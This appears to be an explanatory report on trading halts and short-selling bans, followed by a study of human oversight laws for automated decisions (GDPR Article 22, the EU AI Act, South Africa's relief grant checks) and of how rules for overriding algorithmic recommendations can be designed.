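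Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) modelled the effect mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a set percentage from its starting level. One group of investors is more optimistic than the other. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The optimists may borrow to hold more shares, which is safe enough as long as they can sell if the news turns bad. When the market is about to close, they can't risk any debt, so they sell. The price then falls to whatever the pessimists will pay, even if the pessimists own very little of the wealth.

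In a simplified example, optimists think a share is worth $110 and pessimists think it is worth $90. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is $106 without a circuit breaker, but falls to $90 when a trading halt is imminent. If the two groups are equally wealthy, it falls only from $100 to $90. An imminent halt therefore lowers the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

Because investors anticipate this, the optimists reduce their debts earlier, and prices become lower and more volatile well before the threshold. The circuit breaker makes very large price swings within a day less likely but medium-sized ones more likely. The model also implies that regulators shouldn't rely on old data to choose a threshold. If a market without a circuit breaker fell by 5% once in five years, a 5% threshold would stop trading more often than that, because the threshold itself would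 make such falls more frequent.

This first version of the model assumed a market with no flaws for a halt to correct, so halts in it were bound to do harm. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does harm when it stops people from trading to share risks, and it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

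They also tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, Vereckey reports. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold, as the model predicts. This evidence is suggestive, but a 6% fall in a day usually follows bad news, which would make the market volatile even without a circuit breaker. Prices have come that close to a threshold on very few days, so it is hard to tell whether the circuit breaker or the news caused the volatility.

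### China's four-day experiment

In January 2016, after a turbulent year, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

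Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment, and increased volatility and speculation. The market might have fallen far on both days without a circuit breaker, but the speed of the second fall on 4 January is what one would expect if investors were rushing to sell before trading halted.

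The small gap between the thresholds probably contributed. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would leave everyone unable to trade until the next day. Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow Jones index, about 2.6 percentage points apart. Trading stopped for half an hour at the first threshold, and the market reached the second within 24 minutes of reopening. The current American thresholds are much wider apart. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the market hit the 7% threshold four times in ten days but never reached 13%. These episodes had different causes and are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that a regulator who wants a short halt should set the next threshold well away from the first.

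In Vereckey's article, Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, adds that China should have set wider limits than the United States because its share prices normally move more. He also found no obvious signs that the American market was malfunctioning as it neared the threshold in March 2020, so the halts might not have been needed.

### Falling prices and missing buyers

A halt is more likely to help when prices are falling because buyers have disappeared than when they are falling because of news. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% in a few minutes, although nothing had happened in that time to make the companies 5% less valuable. But if the government publishes terrible employment figures, prices ought to fall, and a halt only delays the fall.

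Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied automatic halts in the E-mini just after the release of economic data. Prices often departed from the level the news seemed to justify, mostly by overshooting it. They argue that simple trigger rules cause this by preventing prices from reflecting news at once and by giving traders bad incentives. The halts may also tend to follow news that is unusually hard to interpret, which could itself cause some overshooting.

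A rule based only on prices can't distinguish between these two situations. Chen recommends that regulators also look for direct signs of disorderly trading. In 2010, one such sign would have been the drop in waiting buy orders to less than 1% of their morning level. But traders would find a more complicated trigger harder to predict, and they might withdraw early out of caution.

### Bans on short selling

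A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, many regulators banned or restricted short selling because they feared it was driving down share prices, especially of banks. Unlike a circuit breaker, such a ban is a decision officials make at the time, and it restricts only sellers.

Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, compared shares under a ban with similar shares that were not, which was possible because countries imposed and lifted their bans on different dates and often applied them to different shares. The bans made shares harder to trade, especially those of small companies and those without listed options, which investors can often use to bet against a share they can't sell short. Prices also took longer to reflect new information, especially in falling markets.

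The bans also failed to support share prices, except possibly those of American financial companies. Even that exception is doubtful, because the American ban coincided with the announcement of a government bank rescue, which would have raised those prices anyway. According to Next Finance's *Short-selling bans unlikely to prevent share price slides*, the study covered 30 countries, and markets that were already hard to trade in suffered most.

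Regulators tend to ban short selling in the companies they are most worried about, so in a simple comparison, some effects of those companies' existing troubles would look like effects of the ban. The bans' different dates reduce this problem but don't remove it. Still, if the bans did raise prices, as regulators wanted, the remaining bias would have to be large enough to hide the rise across many countries.

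### The case for halts

Supporters of halts argue that traders need time to find out what is happening. According to Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper, Greenwald and Stein formalized this argument in 1991, arguing that when information spreads slowly, a halt can let more of it reach potential buyers, who then trade on better terms. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that a halt gives brokers time to contact their clients and collect money to cover losses. After the 2010 crash, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in a statement on the preliminary findings.

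The best practical evidence for halts is still the five-second pause in 2010, but it doesn't necessarily support longer ones. The model by Chen and colleagues concerns investors who can't sell for the rest of the day, and the fear of being locked in for five seconds should be much weaker. But a very short pause may not give people enough time to take in important news. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee that reviewed the crash raised this worry, although it thought the pause had worked well on the day.

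Simulations offer some further support. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used artificial traders to compare halts with price limits, which forbid trades outside a set range but let trading continue within it. The two were about equally good at preventing falls when they used the same price range and time window. Halts were preferable only for individual shares, and only when a mistaken order had caused the fall. Such results depend on how the designers expect traders to behave, so they are weaker evidence than real trades.

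### Overruling a portfolio program

A private investor who overrules an automated portfolio usually trades too little to move prices, so the ordinary break-even reasoning applies. *Adding Your Two Cents May Cost a Lot Over the Long Term* (2012), by the fund manager Joel Greenblatt, compares two kinds of account at his firm, which used a formula to draw up a list of shares. Clients could let the firm trade from the list on a fixed plan or choose for themselves what to buy from it and when. In the two years to April 2011, the automatic accounts gained 84.1% after costs and the self-managed ones 59.4%, while the S&P 500 returned 62.7%.

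Greenblatt thought these clients had avoided companies that looked alarming but later did well, and had sold after losses. That is plausible, but he was selling the automatic service, and clients chose their own type of account. Share prices also rose strongly in those two years, so anyone who kept some money in cash would have fallen behind. The same caution might have helped in a falling market.

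Rejecting automated advice probably costs some investors much more than others. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a tool that recommended trades to customers of an Indian broker. Customers who had held fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely after adopting it, and their results improved. Those who had held more than ten traded more but did no better on average. Investors in the second group would have lost little by ignoring the tool, and might have saved on trading fees.

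Professional managers face a harder choice when a model that has worked for years suddenly starts losing money. In August 2007, many funds that traded by formula lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on three successive days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth. A manager who overruled the model and sold everything after the third day would have lost about 6.7%. Leaving the model running for one more day would have reduced the loss to about 1.2%.

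Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses began when one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. If so, every manager who overruled a model to reduce risk added to the other funds' losses, much as the dealers who withdrew in 2010 did. But many of these funds had borrowed heavily. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple the simulated strategy's positions would have lost about a quarter of its money in three days, and its lenders might have forced it to sell before the recovery. Selling some holdings on the first day could have been right for that fund, even though the model turned out to be sound.

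## Do laws that require human oversight achieve their purpose?

Human oversight laws require a person to monitor an automated system and be able to correct or stop it. Legislators can require this for decisions about credit, benefits and jail, which are slow enough for a person to check, unlike individual trading orders. Whether these laws work depends on what counts as oversight and what it should protect, and the main laws differ on both.

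### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) restricts automated decisions. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies only to decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

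Article 22 applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, such as when software refuses a loan by itself. A lender can easily try to avoid it by having a clerk click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it, then claiming that a person decided.

A similar gap opens when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details and weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that she couldn't get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA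 didn't have to explain the lender's decision and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

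The test is sensible, but it sets no figure for "strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score clearly determines the outcome. If it refuses 80, a court would have to judge whether the score does. A bank could lower its refusals from 98 to 80 by letting staff approve 18 more applicants at random, which would make the process look more human without improving the decisions.

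### A check before the decision or after it

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used by employers, lenders, benefit offices and courts. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

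These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody can therefore say how Article 14 works in practice, though earlier experiments give reason to doubt that awareness is enough. The doctors in Pakistan described above had all been trained to use AI, and still did worse when its advice contained errors.

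Automation bias may also be hard to prove in court. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so there is often no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. A supplier might design a hiring tool to select equal shares of men and women, while the employer thinks fairness means ignoring sex. It isn't clear whether the employer's overseer has to follow the supplier's definition. If she accepts a recommendation that a rejected applicant considers unfair, she may have trusted the tool too much or simply agreed with it. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias for now.

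The United Kingdom now allows more automated decision-making. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made this change, lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so having a clerk merely click "refuse" no longer changes how the decision is classified.

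Britain therefore lets the system decide by default and has a person review complaints, so the people affected have to notice the errors. In practice, British and EU rules differ less than they appear to, because the GDPR's exceptions already allow a good deal of automation with a human check afterwards.

### What oversight is for besides accuracy

Article 22 of the GDPR has purposes besides reducing errors. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, connects it with human dignity and the principle that nobody should be the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, a woman who loses her benefit is entitled to a hearing from someone who can understand her situation, even if the decision stays the same. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, similarly treats empathy and accountability as parts of fairness.

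The right to contest a decision has the more practical purpose of letting people correct errors. If a database still lists a job that the woman left last year, then to correct it, she has to find out what the system relied on and find someone willing to read her dismissal letter. Oversight should also give her someone she can ask for reasons and whom a court or a manager can hold responsible for the decision.

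These purposes require different things of the reviewer. A sympathetic official with no power to change the result might satisfy the first, at least partly. The second requires a reviewer who can consider new evidence. It is unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for a decision unless she had the time and authority to make a different one. A law that requires only a human signature may achieve none of these purposes.

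Software can also limit what the responsible person can decide. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that American disability examiners must use to assess claims. It sets the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see, then produces the official explanation of their decision. If the program leaves out a lawful line of reasoning, the examiner who formally decides the claim can't use it, and a court reading the explanation can't tell that it was unavailable to her.

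### Can people do what the laws ask?

The best-known critique of these laws, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 rely on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably, because the evidence suggests that human overseers can't do the job the policies give them.

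An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone approve every decision without examining it. The second kind relies on people to override in the right cases, and Green cites studies in which they mostly don't. The third kind requires oversight to be "meaningful", which none of the documents defines, though they generally expect reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand the system and to consider all the relevant information. Reviewers in courts are already free to disagree. In experiments Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when these were wrong, and seeing how a model worked made its errors harder to catch. Considering all the relevant information is difficult because a risk score tends to make people give risk more weight than other considerations, often without their noticing.

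Some guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really overseeing it. This could do harm when the system is usually right, because a reviewer who feels she should disagree often will have to overrule correct decisions.

Green's second argument is that oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required a written warning to accompany them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

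Oversight can also move the blame to junior staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said the technology hadn't failed, though he had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but their superiors had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

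Later evidence shows that Green's first argument is too sweeping. Tax inspectors in Senegal chose better audits than a formula did, and merchants at a spare-parts chain raised profits by correcting its forecasts. Green acknowledges that child protection workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's wrong scores. His view fits bail judges and recruiters better. The argument about blame is stronger, because it would hold even if reviewers caught most errors. An agency that can blame a reviewer has less reason to fix the system. But the SCHUFA ruling shows that the law can also hold the company that produces the score responsible.

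Green wants each agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human overseers. This process would be slow, and the agency would also need to test how well its existing staff make the decision, since an imperfect algorithm may still be better than what it replaces.

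### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return, which stood in for repaying a loan.

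The researchers trained two kinds of AI on these results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw how it had graded each characteristic, and the researchers told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose added up more sums or sent back more money.

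| | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, despite the warning. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

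The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely, however. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences for men or women, and for Germans or Italians, also affected their choices, but about as much with either AI as with none, so the advice didn't help them discriminate more effectively.

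The study compares people who had the generic AI with people who had none. It shows that introducing a biased tool can make decisions more biased even if a person has the last word. Testing whether the person's review helps would require comparing the same decisions with those of the AI alone. The reviewers followed the AI's advice so loosely that they probably discriminated against women much less than it would have by itself. If the AI recommended the man in 100 pairs and reviewers agreed in 55, they would hire 55 men and 45 women, rather than 100 men. However, people who ignore nearly half of all advice will also reject much good advice.

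The experiment also gave the professionals little reason to prevent discrimination. Nobody told them to correct the AI's bias, and their pay depended on choosing the best performers. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Overseers who had clear instructions, and whose pay did not depend on their choices, might prevent more discrimination.

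### Protecting rights without fewer errors

The accuracy of the two AIs suggests a reply to Green. In the hiring task, the generic model was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. A reviewer who ignored gender and nationality, as the law generally requires of employers, might choose slightly worse performers. Her overrides would look like errors in a study that measured only performance, even though they protected applicants' rights.

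Review can also be worthwhile when it replaces one kind of error with a less serious one. If half of a reviewer's reversals of food benefit refusals are wrong, she replaces wrongful refusals with an equal number of overpayments. The number of errors stays the same, but her review still does some good if the law treats going without food as worse than an overpayment.

In Allegheny County, child protection workers narrowed the racial gap in investigations, although their effect on accuracy was mixed. But Green could fairly answer that a fault affecting thousands of people should be fixed in the system rather than case by case. Reviewers are most useful for facts specific to one person, such as a dismissal letter, and only if they are allowed to consider those facts.

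### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the system in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Under rules from April 2022, people had to apply online, and the results of automated checks were in many cases final. The checks looked for signs of a job in government databases and signs of income in applicants' bank accounts.

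Any deposit could count as income, so if a man sent his unemployed sister money to buy medicine for their mother, the bank check could make her look ineligible. Gaffley reports that the databases were also outdated and full of errors. As a result, they probably showed some unemployed people as having jobs. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though the government had estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. Faulty checks don't account for the whole fall, because the government also set a very low income limit.

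Unsuccessful applicants could appeal only online. The two organisations that sued the government said that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The 33% may not apply to the people who appealed, but if it did, at least 32 of every 100 appellants would have been entitled to the grant and not received it. A reviewer who looks only at the records that led to a refusal will nearly always confirm it.

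South Africa's ban on automated decisions didn't prevent any of this. Green lists the country among those whose laws prohibit solely automated decisions by default, and the ban took effect in 2020, the year the grant began. Such bans usually have exceptions, and they depend on enforcement.

In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only applications and the bank and database checks were unlawful. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that the court found they had an ulterior purpose. The Treasury had set a budget that didn't cover everyone who qualified, and the agencies had stayed within it by using procedural barriers to keep eligible people out. If that is right, better reviewers would have solved little, because every successful appeal would have used up more of the budget and the agencies had a reason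 to keep appeals from succeeding. Australia's Robodebt scheme also had a fault in its basic method.

The court ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time, and the government appealed. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The judges reserved judgment. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the government has extended the grant to March 2028 but is waiting for the ruling before settling its plans for a permanent replacement.

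## How can the right to override be designed so that it helps?

Oversight laws require that somebody can override a system, but they mostly leave organisations to decide who may do so, in which cases, and what that person sees first. Many experiments measure how well people and AI perform together, but few compare different override rules.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

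The result depended heavily on whether the AI or the people were better on their own. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, so giving people the last word did harm. Where people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. One study in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, though their analysis can't confirm it.

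The type of task also mattered. The combination fell 0.27 short of the better of the two when people chose from a fixed set of options, as in nearly all the decisions described so far. It was 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image, though there were too few results to be sure this gain was real. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

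Newer AI doesn't seem to have removed the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022–23. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (0.35). The loss is less certain than the gain, because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, call the evidence on clinicians who work with language models preliminary and highly uncertain.

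Laboratory participants also have less at stake than a judge or a loan officer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by paid online workers. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a flat rate, with no bonus for good decisions.

### Who may override, and how often

If some people are better than others at knowing when to overrule a system, an organisation could allow overrides only by staff whose past overrides have helped. This skill seems to last, at least among the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

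But those judges averaged about 600 cases each. Most staff have a much shorter record of overrides, so some will look good by luck. If 100 officials make 20 overrides each, and each override has an even chance of being right, about six officials will still get at least 14 right. An organisation that gave only those six the authority to override would gain nothing. Checking their next 20 overrides before deciding would identify most of those who had only been lucky.

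A good record may also reflect the cases a person handles. At the car-parts retailer, where overrides helped only for new products, a buyer who mostly handled those would have looked more skilled than her colleagues. The retailer could have let all buyers override the software for new products only. The evidence for dividing authority by type of case is better than for dividing it by person, because the retailer's experiment measured the effect directly.

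A cap on the number of overrides helps most if people give up their worst ones first. Suppose an office makes 30 overrides a month, 12 right and 18 wrong, which adds 6 errors compared with never overriding. If a cap of 15 removes right and wrong overrides evenly, 6 right and 9 wrong remain, which still adds 3 errors. If staff keep the overrides they have the best grounds for, they might be right 10 times and wrong 5 times, which would mean 5 fewer errors than never overriding. None of the field studies described so far tested a cap in this way. Staff may also get around a cap, as pretrial officers could under Virginia's 15% guideline.

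A cap on overrides is most dangerous when the system breaks. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 30%, staff who may override only 10% of cases can correct at most a third of the errors. A sudden rise in overrides is a useful warning, so a high override rate would be better used to trigger a review of the system than to block further overrides.

When the system produces a number, an organisation can cap how far people may change it, which limits the damage from a bad adjustment. But at the supply-chain companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, large adjustments were the useful ones, so a rule against small adjustments would have worked better.

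### Asking for a reason

Requiring people to give a reason for each override makes overriding more work, which deters good overrides as well as bad ones. When Beck and colleagues made people type in a correct figure for each one they rejected, the harm from losing good overrides and the benefit from preventing bad ones roughly cancelled out.

A reason for an override is more useful if it has to name a fact that someone else can check. Kentucky accepted "flight risk" from its judges, a reason that could apply to almost anyone. "Starts a new job on Monday, contract attached" is much harder to write without grounds. Checkable reasons also let a supervisor find out later which kinds of fact led to good overrides, and they may point designers to an input that the formula lacks.

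Staff with strong grounds for an override will often go to some trouble to make it, as child protection workers in Allegheny County did when their tool malfunctioned. The greater danger may be that staff who must justify only their overrides find it easier to accept every recommendation. An office could counter this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the system.

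### Sending some cases to people

An organisation can let the system decide clear cases and send the rest to a person. If the system's probabilities are accurate, cases near the threshold are the safest to hand over. The share of wrong recommendations there is close to the break-even share, so even badly chosen overrides do little net harm, and a person with a modest amount of information that the system lacks can do some good.

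Weak evidence supports dividing the work between people and AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned each of them separate parts of a task this way. The combinations outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations also did better when people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

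Unusual cases are harder to route because a system can be confident about a case unlike anything in its data, so its own uncertainty won't always identify the cases a person should review. People may be no better at such cases than the system. According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested three tasks using examples that differed from the AI's training data, and people with the AI's help did no better than the AI alone. A person is more likely to help if she can get information the system lacks, for instance by phoning an employer, than if she sees only the fields the system has already used.

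### Judging before seeing the advice

To keep a reviewer from anchoring on the system's score, an office can have her record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that designs that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI.

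Recording the first judgement also lets the office combine it with the system's by formula. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements have a well-documented record of outperforming either alone. A property valuer could therefore submit her figure and let a formula weight the two, instead of deciding herself how far to move the system's figure.

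Having people write down their own answer before they see the system's recommendation takes more time than having them only review the recommendation. People may also defend an answer once they have written it down, and so reject sound advice more often. An office that tries this should count how often its staff reject sound advice and how often they accept bad advice.

### Advice designed for the response it provokes

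The most accurate recommendation doesn't always lead to the best decision, because people follow some recommendations and reject others. McLaughlin and Spiess divide the expected loss from a set of recommendations into two parts. The first is the loss if people followed every recommendation they received, and decided as usual when they received none. The second is the change in loss caused by how people actually respond, which a designer ignores by considering only accuracy.

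In a hiring experiment, participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

In a simplified example, ten applicants share a personality type. Five are engineers, who are all good workers, but only one of the other five is. Since six of the ten are good, the most accurate single recommendation is to hire them all, but a manager who follows it hires four bad workers. If the algorithm instead recommends rejecting all ten, it is wrong about six. But a manager who knows that engineers are always good will overrule it for those five and follow it for the rest, so she makes only one mistake.

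McLaughlin and Spiess tested four algorithms on 1,083 people:

| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate on its own | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Same, but no advice where the right answer depended on the job | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Designed for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Designed for applicants other than engineers, with some advice withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

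People overrode the best algorithm more often than the most accurate one, so an employer that chose software by how often staff complied would have picked the wrong one. Withholding some of the most accurate algorithm's advice also helped. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, which found that people rely more on advice when they don't always get it. When the algorithm was designed around engineers, withholding some of its advice brought no further gain, perhaps because the rules became too complicated.

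The researchers knew exactly what the participants knew, whereas an employer usually has data only on how managers decided without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess propose using those data to find where managers tend to make mistakes and aiming recommendations at those cases. Participants also had to understand the algorithm. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and among these 376 the differences between algorithms were mostly not significant.

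An algorithm like this also relies on managers to ignore it for engineers. A new manager who doesn't know to do this will turn away good engineers, and so will experienced managers who gradually stop checking. And a company would struggle to explain to a rejected engineer why its software recommended against her when the designers expected managers to overrule it.

### Testing when to give advice and when to follow it

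A trial that provides a recommendation in some cases and hides it in others can show where the advice is useful. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's errors with and without the tool's recommendation at different scores for missing court, new arrests and violence. They used the comparison to look for a simple rule, based on those scores, for when to show her the recommendation.

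When the outcome was new arrests, the best rule was to show the judge the recommendation only if the first two scores were fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. This would have lowered the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

Finding out when the judge should follow the tool is harder, because the tool never made the decisions in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore recommended following it only where it would do better than the judge under the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes. This rule again left only the highest-risk cases, and the guaranteed gain was 0.4 points. Improvements this small are hard to tell from chance in a trial of 1,891 hearings. But the method suits courts and other bodies where the law requires a person to decide, because only the advice varies at random.

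### Telling people how their overrides turned out

Staff can't learn when to overrule a system if they never find out whether they were right. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the correct answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

In studies without feedback, people and AI together did 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In studies with feedback, they did 0.12 better, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The contrast was larger when people also saw an explanation of the AI's advice: a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. An explanation may help only people who can check it against outcomes. This idea is promising but not established, because no study assigned feedback at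 random and the gain of 0.30 comes from only 24 results.

People often get slow and incomplete feedback at work, and they can draw the wrong lesson from a single dramatic outcome, as the weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done. A regular summary of how all of a judge's decisions turned out, as far as the court can tell, would probably help her more than news of the worst ones.

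### Why a short trial can mislead

People change how they use a system as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this.

Suppose staff make 20 errors per 100 cases without advice. In their first week with it they make 15, so the immediate effect is 5 fewer errors. After six months they have stopped checking carefully and make 22. Wang and Baiocchi call the change from 15 to 22 the habituation effect. A two-week trial would have favoured the system, although it adds 2 errors in the long run. If the office then withdraws the advice and staff make 24 errors without it, they have also become worse at the work. Advice can also confuse people at first but help once they learn its weaknesses.

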